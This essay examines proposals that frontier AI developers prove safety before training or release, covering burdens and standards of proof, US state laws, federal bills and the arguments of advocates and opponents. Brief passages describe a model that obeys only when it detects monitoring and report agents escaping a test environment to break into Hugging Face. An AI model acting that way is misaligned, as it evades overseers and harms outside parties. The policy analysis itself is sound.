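# The case for requiring AI developers to prove safety before they proceed

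## What it means to put the burden of proof on the developer

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. A company may sell most new products until somebody shows that they do harm. Some researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI executives think that companies building the most powerful AI systems should instead have to show that a system is safe before training it, or at least before releasing it. The proposal concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

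In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a scheme for regulators. They define affirmative safety as a developer's duty to present evidence, before going ahead, that its activities keep risk below a set level. People who support this duty can still disagree about whom the developer must convince, how strong the evidence must be, and when the developer must stop and present it.

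### Who loses when nobody knows

Courts need burdens of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when they are unsure. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, so a jury with a reasonable doubt acquits. In a civil suit the claimant usually carries it, and a judge who finds the two accounts equally believable dismisses the claim. Neither result means the court found that the defendant did nothing wrong.

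The burden of proof matters only in uncertain cases. If testers found that a model reliably coached beginners through making a nerve agent, a regulator with the power to act could stop it whoever bore the burden. A spelling checker would be allowed either way. The argument about AI is over the models in between, for which the tests so far support no firm conclusion.

American law uses "burden of proof" for two different duties. A burden of production requires a party to present enough evidence for the question to be considered. A burden of persuasion requires a party to convince whoever decides, and the party loses if it fails. The US Supreme Court distinguished the two in a 1981 case about a woman who accused her employer of sex discrimination. The Court held that the employer had to produce a lawful reason for its decisions but did not have to convince anyone that the reason was the true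 one. The burden of persuasion stayed with the employee throughout.

Existing AI statutes mostly impose a burden of production, which requires developers to present evidence but not to prove safety. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer (one with yearly revenue above $500 million) to publish a report before or when it releases a model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that publishes an alarming summary has met this duty, and the duty itself does not stop it from releasing the model the same day.

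As a partial exception, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act also require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that had written "no release without a demonstration of safety" into its framework would therefore be legally required to keep that promise. But it could rewrite the framework if it published the new version and a justification within thirty days. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for each later one.

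A burden of persuasion requires someone outside the company who can refuse. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead anyway. The deadline in effect puts the burden of proof on the evaluator, because once it passes, the developer can release a model even if nobody has settled whether it is safe.

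### How strong the evidence has to be

The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. For some graver matters, such as committing a mentally ill person to hospital against their will, American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, enough to create a firm belief. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is still less than certainty, since a jury may convict despite a far-fetched doubt.

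When people in this debate speak of "proving" that a model is safe, they mean something closer to what engineers do in older dangerous industries, which is to show that accidents will be rare enough, and almost never mean a mathematical proof. Wasil and colleagues point to American nuclear regulation, under which a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. They also cite an international standard for electronic safety equipment, in which the rarest class of failure, labeled "incredible", still includes failures with a probability just under one in ten million.

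Some researchers want formal proofs, for example that a training process or a piece of hardware has a particular property. Wasil and colleagues include such proofs among the evidence that a regulator might request, but add that few formal guarantees of safety exist for frontier systems.

The standard of proof is different from the risk threshold, which is the highest probability of a stated harm that a regulator will accept. Wasil and colleagues offer 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. The standard of proof is how sure the regulator must be that the true risk is below the threshold. A developer might be able to show with near certainty that it meets a lax threshold but have only a fair case that it meets a strict one.

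The standard of proof also determines how often the burden matters. Suppose that an authority, after reading all the evidence, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model exceeds the risk threshold. If the standard is "more likely than not", the outcome is the same whoever carries the burden, because a regulator who had to show excessive risk would fail and a developer who had to show acceptable risk would succeed. If the standard is 95 per cent for whichever side carries the burden, both would fail, so the model's release depends entirely on which of them had to make the case. At that standard the burden decides every case in which the chance of excessive risk lies between 5 and 95 per cent, whereas under "more likely than not" it decides only exact ties. A proposal to move the burden is therefore seriously incomplete if it doesn't say how strong the evidence must be.

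### Where the developer would have to stop

A legislature could place the demand at three points: before a large training run, before internal deployment, and before public release.

Before a training run, the company has no finished model to test. It can offer results from smaller models, forecasts of the larger model's abilities, and plans for protecting the model from theft or halting the run if something goes wrong. A rule that applies at this stage must also define which models count as large. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

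Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the developer's company, before or without public release. At this stage staff can test the model, but they may also be using it for the company's own software and research. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger the public report. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary may well arrive after the use has begun.

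A developer can present the most evidence at public release, because it then has both the finished model and the safeguards it plans to ship. Examination by an outside authority at this stage is called premarket review, which medicines already go through. If this were the only check, it would come too late for a model that had been stolen or had caused problems inside the company before release.

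The duty Wasil and colleagues describe applies to development as well as deployment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also cover more than deployment. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

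### Before the harm or after it

All of these controls apply before a model causes harm. The main alternative is liability afterward, where the company releases the model when it likes and pays if the model injures someone. In theory, the prospect of paying makes the company careful before release, and no official has to judge a model that has not yet hurt anybody. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant must still prove that the company's conduct caused the injury. Two other bills that Crowell & Moring describes would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws.

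Control before harm and a burden of proof on the developer are separate ideas, though people often treat them as one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power operates before harm, but the Secretary would first have to find that there is a danger. Under Anthropic's draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to go to a federal judge to halt a model. In both cases the government has to show the danger. A legislature could also do the reverse, leaving everything to lawsuits but requiring the developer in each suit to prove that it had taken proper care.

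A developer can also take on the burden of proof without a statute, by adopting a policy of holding back any model it cannot show to be safe and answering only to its own board. Advocates therefore need separate arguments for three conclusions: that society should act before harm occurs, that the developer should carry the burden of proof, and that the law should require it to do so. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster supports the first conclusion much more directly than the other two.

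### One model under both rules

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to sell access to it. Its safety team has listed forty ways a criminal might misuse the model, from breaking into a water company's network to supplying the missing steps in a recipe for a toxin. The testers have time for twenty-five. Each time, the model either refuses or gives answers no more useful than a search engine's. The remaining fifteen involve long projects in which the model would work for days with outside software, and nobody has built a good test for them yet.

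Suppose first that others must show that the model is dangerous. A regulator who wants to stop the release has twenty-five reassuring results and fifteen blanks. A blank is not evidence of danger, so the company releases the model.

Now suppose that the developer must show safety, to a high standard. The same fifteen missing results count against the company, and the regulator holds the model back. The company can build the missing tests. It can offer a version without access to outside software, which would rule out the fifteen long projects. Or it can submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the twenty-five tests were demanding enough to make up for the missing ones, though the regulator might not accept it. If the company had to meet a lower standard, and show only that safety was more likely than not, twenty-five clean results might be enough for it to release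 the model, even with the burden on the developer.

A duty only to produce evidence would also allow the company to release the model, along with a statement that it had tested twenty-five of forty risks. Liability after harm would allow the release too, and the fifteen untested risks would matter only after someone had exploited one of them and the victims had sued.

Both rules apply to the same model and the same test results. If the model is harmless, the company loses months of income and its customers lose months of use under the rule that holds it back. If one of the fifteen routes works, the rule that allows release gives a usable tool to the first criminal who finds that route. Nobody can tell at the time which is the case, so the choice between the rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how often each would happen.

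### Where the burden lay in December 2026

In early December 2026, neither American nor European law generally required frontier developers to persuade an authority that a model was safe before training it, using it internally or releasing it.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. A White House order of June 2026 provided only for what Khan calls voluntary preclearance. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and one of its two authors was rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

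California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, requires developers to publish and report but does not make them wait for approval. Two state laws from September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require an audit as a condition of doing business, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

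New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the Act doesn't require it to include anything about the model's safety.

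The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not require official approval before release. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice also agree to proceed only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable.

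## What the advocates ask for and why

People make this demand for different reasons. Some are computer scientists who fear a catastrophe. Others criticize the big technology companies and point to harms that AI is already causing. More recently, several legislators and the head of an AI company have asked for something similar.

### Researchers who fear a catastrophe

Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator set a separate risk threshold for each kind of disaster it wants to prevent. In their list of eight examples, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks, other serious threats to national security and AI systems that escape human control. It is 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power and for an unexpected economic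 shock.

Wasil and colleagues do not say what period or activity each of these illustrative limits covers, and the choice makes a large difference. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 for each model, and companies released fifty models that only just met it, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 2,000, assuming the risks were independent. A limit of 1 in 100,000 for the whole industry would be fifty times stricter.

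A developer could take its evidence from the model's behaviour, its inner workings or the training process. The company's own practices would count too, such as its protection against theft, its safety culture and its emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues don't want to rely on behaviour alone, and one test they suggest shows why. Two models give identical answers to the same questions, but one follows the developer's instructions while the other follows them only when it detects monitoring. The developer would have to tell the two apart by looking inside them.

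They also cite a warning from the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier flights had landed safely despite unexpected damage to the seals in the booster rockets. Feynman wrote that those landings did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage. By the same reasoning, a model's clean record is weak evidence of safety if its developers do not understand how it works.

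In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, including several of the best-known researchers in machine learning, argue that society can't treat coming frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". They say current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because it may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. They also doubt that governments can build up enough expertise in time to do the testing themselves. They therefore want the developer, which knows its own system well, to make a safety case for its plans. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and auditors to assess the case, run their own tests, and hold the company liable if its claims proved false.

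The advocates' doubt about government expertise also applies to their own proposal, because an agency that cannot test a model properly may be unable to recognise a bad safety case. Checking a safety case usually takes less work than building one, and outside auditors could help, but the agency would still need people who can find the flaws.

Bengio and colleagues also think the duty could win support from people who disagree about how capable AI will become. A weak model is easier to show safe because it can do less. The burden on developers would therefore be light if progress slowed, and would grow heavier only as models became more capable.

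Some people in the field would accept a weaker rule, under which a company could release a model if an independent testing team had found nothing wrong with it. Advocates of affirmative safety object that this leaves the burden of proof with the testers, who usually have less money, less experience with the model and less access to it than the company. They prefer the US approach to medicines, in which the manufacturer runs the trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results before the drug goes on sale.

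### Critics of corporate power

*Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) starts from present harms, including scams, election manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy. The AI Now Institute, a research group, wrote the framework with two campaigning organisations, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The three groups are suspicious of executives who warn about human extinction. They believe industry leaders call for regulation in public while lobbying in private against rules that would bind them.

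The advocates want companies to prove, at each phase of an AI system's life, that it is not harmful. They argue that injured users and underfunded agencies currently have to prove harm. They have little trust in audits, especially when a company audits itself or pays a contractor to do it. They also distrust voluntary commitments, which Sarah Myers West of AI Now called "no substitute for enforceable regulation" in Accountable Tech's announcement of the framework.

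The framework's main comparison is also with medicines. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so manufacturers spend heavily knowing they may never sell the product. Unlike the catastrophe researchers' proposals, the framework would require companies to show that their systems work as advertised. It would also ban predictive policing, emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing, whatever evidence companies offered.

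By January 2024 the AI Now Institute (2024) had qualified the comparison with medicines, concluding that FDA-style review fits finished applications best. For the underlying general-purpose models, it thought that identifying all the possible harms in advance might be intractable, and that financial regulation could be a better guide. A trial can measure how often a program that reads chest scans is wrong, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its customers will invent after release. The institute's view conflicts seriously with that of the catastrophe researchers, who want the burden of proof to fall on general-purpose models.

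Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose turning the distrust of companies into a legal rule that presumes a high-risk AI system is unlawful until its provider shows otherwise. To obtain a licence, the provider would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and open to correction. The provider's case, or a summary of it, would be public. The duty could apply first to the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for instance systems that affect more than a million people. Licences would supplement lawsuits and audits.

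Part of their case is that fines and lawsuits may not deter companies, because a company that expects a small fine will treat it as a cost of doing business, and litigation can take years to set a precedent. Their other argument does not depend on a catastrophe. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Some users had come to depend on these services and suffered when they lost them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were warranted, but by that stage the regulator would have hurt people whether it acted or not. The regulator could have avoided this dilemma if the companies had needed to justify their products before launch.

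By 2026 people from the two camps were signing the same letters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote to Senate leaders in September with groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports. They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They did not say whether a developer could proceed if an audit was inconclusive.

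### An executive and some legislators

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have power over the release of frontier models. Until then Anthropic had supported mainly disclosure rules for AI developers. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created useless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. If a company sets its safety requirements too early, he writes, the ones that matter little can take 95 per cent of the effort.

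He now thinks the dangers are clear enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says exposed real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. He compares frontier models with aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The testers could belong to a government agency or to government-authorised private organisations. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

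The essay is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Blocking any model that does not meet a high standard would mean the developer loses in doubtful cases. But Amodei's list of specific measures would let the government act if it determined, based on outside tests, that a model presented unacceptable risks. Under that wording, a model with fifteen untested risks might well go on sale, because a missing test result does not establish a danger. Anthropic's later draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, puts the burden on the government.

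Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in September 2025, introducing a bill that would keep an advanced model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill would place the evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to send it information before deployment, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office.

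A year later Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A developer can more easily prove that it took reasonable steps than that the remaining risk is acceptable, because it could take every precaution known to the industry and still have little idea how dangerous its model was.

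The most far-reaching bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would need the department's authorisation even to develop certain advanced models. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, a theoretical system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, so developers would have no opportunity to prove such a system safe.

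| Proposal | Systems covered | Where the developer must stop | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | High-risk advanced AI | Before development and before deployment | A regulator, using thresholds that it sets |
| Bengio and colleagues | The few most powerful models | Before high-risk steps, including during development | Government, with outside auditors |
| AI Now Institute and partners | Large models and automated decision systems | At each phase of the system's life | Regulators |
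| Malgieri and Pasquale | Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Before sale | A public licensing authority |
| Amodei | Models above a computing threshold | Before release, with possible withdrawal later | Government, after third-party tests |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Advanced AI models | Before deployment | A programme in the Department of Energy |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Certain advanced models | Before development and before deployment | A new federal department |

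These proposals can treat the same system very differently. A modest program that screens a million job applicants would need a licence under Malgieri and Pasquale's plan, but Wasil and colleagues' plan and Amodei's would not cover it. A very powerful model that a company used only for its own research would fall under Wasil and colleagues' plan from the start, but would need a licence under Malgieri and Pasquale's only when the company tried to sell it.

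### Which argument supports which conclusion

Advocates make eight main arguments, and each mostly supports only one of three conclusions: early action, a burden on the developer, or a legal duty. They often present these arguments as a single case.

Four of the arguments favour acting before harm occurs. The most familiar is that some harm is irreversible. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, as Bengio and colleagues fear, no court could put that right, whereas a company that had waited a year for nothing could still release its model. This argument holds only if the disaster is likely enough to justify waiting. A related argument is that some harm is uninsurable. A company with $500 billion in assets cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little, and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. This second argument would fail if insurers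 found a way to cover the whole loss, but the first would still hold because compensation cannot reverse deaths.

Advocates also point to a proof-of-harm trap, in which a regulator that needs evidence of harm before it can act must wait for the harm to happen. The AI Now Institute observes that enforcement often comes too late to repair the damage. This problem does not arise where a laboratory test can reveal the danger in time. The remaining argument for early action is that a company can offer a new model to millions of people at once, and they may depend on it by the time an authority reacts, as the Italian bans showed. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can also change or withdraw it quickly, which weakens the argument for some products.

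Even if all four are sound, the government could still carry the burden of proof, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The proof-of-harm trap suggests that a government with that burden would often fail to stop a dangerous model. Moving the burden to the developer would help, but letting the government act on weaker evidence might help too.

The case for putting the burden on the developer therefore needs its own arguments. One is that the developer knows more about the model, since it built it and controls access to it, though someone could accept this and conclude only that the developer should share what it knows. Another is that trained models are opaque. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers can so far test large models only by trial and error, so advocates see no reason to presume that a new one is safe. These two arguments are in some tension, because the more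 opaque a model is, the less the developer's greater knowledge helps. A developer may know more about its model than anyone else and still know too little to prove that it is safe.

Developers' own risk estimates are another reason to put the burden of proof on them. When the head of a company publicly says that AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, the company has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt that most new products get. But such estimates are usually guesses about AI in general over many years, and they may imply very little about the model the company wants to release next month.

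Advocates want the duty written into law mainly because of competition. Bengio and colleagues write that, without breakthroughs in safety research, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take more risks. A company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. Wasil and colleagues also object that companies can ignore the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. If companies reliably kept their promises under pressure, there would be much less need for a law.

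Competition does not determine what the law should require. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their models down, but they would not have to prove safety in advance. Someone who accepted the arguments from irreversibility and competition, but none of those for shifting the burden of proof, could consistently support that bill and oppose Hawley and Blumenthal's. Someone persuaded only by the argument that developers know more about their systems might add no rules on release and instead change who has to prove what in a lawsuit.

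The full demand depends on at least one successful argument for each of the three conclusions and on a burden of proof that developers can meet. Nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe, so a strict duty to prove it would work as a ban until someone learns how.

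## What the opponents hold instead

Many opponents reject the demand for proof because it could work as a ban, but they have their own ideas about how to control AI. Some would let companies release models freely and rely on existing law to deal with harm. Others would strengthen the hospitals, power grids and email systems that attackers might target. A third group accepts that the dangers are serious but doesn't trust any official to decide which models go on sale.

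### Freedom to release by default

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, is a prominent defender of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need prior approval. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy. As R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his position, experimentation should go ahead, with targeted laws against specific abuses, unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a release.

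Thierer does not oppose all legislation. At a hearing on whether the country should have a nationwide AI strategy or follow California, he urged Congress to act promptly (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

The history of encryption illustrates the case for his default. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If its makers had needed to prove that criminals would gain nothing from it, they would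 have failed, because criminals did gain. The example is weaker for models that might cause a catastrophe, because encryption could at worst help people hide crimes.

Supporters of free release also think developers learn to make models safe partly by releasing them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody could have invented modern cybersecurity when software was new. He thinks Anthropic needed large-scale use of its Fable model to improve the model's safeguards.

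Two technology executives defended a version of this view on 15 September 2026. *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one of them, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that he also said a company should hold back a product if it was not confident that the product was safe. This is close to what the advocates want, since a company in doubt would wait, but Huang disagrees with them about whether the law should require it.

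Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the same day that competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be careful (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company whose model does harm will face large liability claims. His example was Meta's decision to delay its Muse system for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same. He also recommended independent evaluators (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

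Self-driving cars offer some independent evidence for the market incentive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cautious company, Waymo, moved ahead, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and left the business. They think safety affected which companies succeeded. But they also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so regulation was partly responsible. They think market forces probably failed in social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a particular product.

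Zuckerberg's incentive protects customers better than it protects strangers. A hacker wants a model that does what he asks, and his victim has no say in which model he buys. Liability could protect such victims if they could trace the harm and the company could pay. Meta's recent history is mixed evidence on whether liability works. Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The sum is large enough for a company to take seriously, but the settlement came long after children had started using the products.

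Someone who prefers lawsuits to licences can still accept some duties before release. In his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) says that negligence law suits a fast-changing technology better than licensing, and one of the draft's provisions on lawsuits expressly leaves existing burdens of proof unchanged. But the draft would require any developer that had spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework stating when it would stop training or deployment and what criteria it must meet to proceed. For three years, the law would also bar states from imposing certain new duties on developers.

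Supporters of free release reject different parts of the advocates' case. Thierer opposes putting the burden of proof on developers, and he accepts controls before harm occurs only when there is a concrete, near-term threat. Ball's draft accepts early action and a legal duty to produce evidence, but not a duty to persuade anyone. Huang and Zuckerberg agree that a company should act early, and at least Huang thinks it should bear the burden of proof in its own decisions, but neither wants the law to require this.

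### Defences outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection, that the question "is this model safe?" usually has no answer. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link.

A phishing email might say only that a project is due tomorrow and that the details are on a web page. A manager could send the same message honestly. The harm is in the web page, which isn't shown to the model, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. A criminal can also split an attack into harmless-looking tasks, such as summarising someone's public profile and drafting a friendly note, and combine the results himself. Biology raises a similar problem, because most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about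 bioengineering.

The harm a model does also depends on how well its targets are protected. If a model can write thousands of persuasive emails an hour, a bank with good filters and secure logins might lose nothing to them, while a hospital with neither might lose control of its records. To prove the model safe, its developer would have to show what customers will do with it and how well everyone else has protected themselves, neither of which the developer controls.

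Older branches of safety engineering avoid this difficulty by assessing a system for a particular use. Engineers judge a self-driving car, for instance, for certain roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that work on frontier models typically looks at dangers beyond any specific application. But even a system built for one use can pass its tests and then fail in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would come too late for an early warning.

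They acknowledge that their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. They also make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children, which they want the model itself to refuse to produce.

The opponents want governments to build resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological weapons, this would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials. Against cyberattacks, it would include paying people who find and report software flaws, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would help whether an attacker used an American model, a foreign one or none.

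Licensing relies on a single barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that models anyone can download were only months behind the best closed ones, so a licence would at most cause a short delay. They also fear that restricting models would take useful tools away from defenders. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and have become standard defensive tools.

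A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave opponents a concrete example. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the case for acting before harm occurs, since a hospital has to repair its systems before an attack. They also accept some mandatory measures, including transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They reject requiring developers to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. Their view is compatible with requiring such proof for a finished product, and they cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices as an example of existing safety limits on AI. On this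 point they are close to the AI Now Institute's later position.

Advocates reply that the argument proves less than it seems to. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues that some make sense within it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

A safety case also concerns a stated use, so a developer need not prove that its model is safe for every purpose. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can control who gets access and which outside software the model connects to, and it can watch for abuse. Its safety case could cover the model together with these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that spotting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. Their objection is much stronger against open-weight models, which anyone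 can download and run, because the developer cannot control how people use them. A duty to prove safety could therefore be hardest to meet for the models that Narayanan and Kapoor want to make widely available for defence.

The opponents' own method also gives developers something narrower to prove. They recommend measuring marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By 2024 they and others had used this method to conclude that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in fake intimate images. The finding about software flaws is now old, since it predates models such as Claude Mythos Preview. But if researchers can estimate marginal risk at all, a regulator could ask a developer to show that it is low.

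The reply is strongest where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into a website, as Hindustan Times reported in *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. The website was Hugging Face, and the incident showed both why defenders need good models and that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, as a resilience supporter would expect, but OpenAI controlled the test and was far better placed than the victim to check the barriers around it.

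Resilience also depends on a capable government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that federal efforts have so far been underwhelming and that the work requires many agencies and private bodies to cooperate. They also accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. So an advocate can support all of their proposals and still want a check on developers while the defences are being built.

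The two policies conflict in places. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging competition and open models might make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone ever built one. They recommend encouraging both cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Distrust of the approving authority

Someone can think that frontier models are dangerous, and that developers know them best, without wanting an official to decide who may sell them. Ball takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and criticises people around the Trump administration who dismissed it. But he thinks a bad future is much more likely if only a few organisations can use the best models, because those few would probably include the federal government and others who are already powerful.

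Economists use the term regulatory capture for what happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. This can happen without bribery. A large company may gain or lose billions from a rule, so it sends experts to every hearing, while each customer has too little at stake to attend and companies that don't exist yet have no one to represent them. The agency relies on the established companies for technical information and often for recruits, and over time it may write their usual methods into its rules. Newcomers then can't afford to follow rules that large companies can follow at little cost. Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious, since the public will blame them for an accident but will rarely notice a useful product that they kept off the market.

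American airlines are a well-documented example. From 1938, a company that wanted to fly passengers between states had to convince the Civil Aeronautics Board that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board in the 1970s found that the board received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged far less on routes of similar length.

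Congress ended the system in 1978, partly by moving the burden of proof. A new airline still had to show that it was fit to operate, but anyone who said the public did not need its service now had to prove it. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its separate power over safety. Advocates can therefore answer that the old board protected incumbents by asking whether the public needed another airline, which is a separate question from safety. That answer works only if "safe enough" has a definite meaning. If an AI regulator never defined acceptable risk, established companies could argue about it as freely as the airlines argued about necessity.

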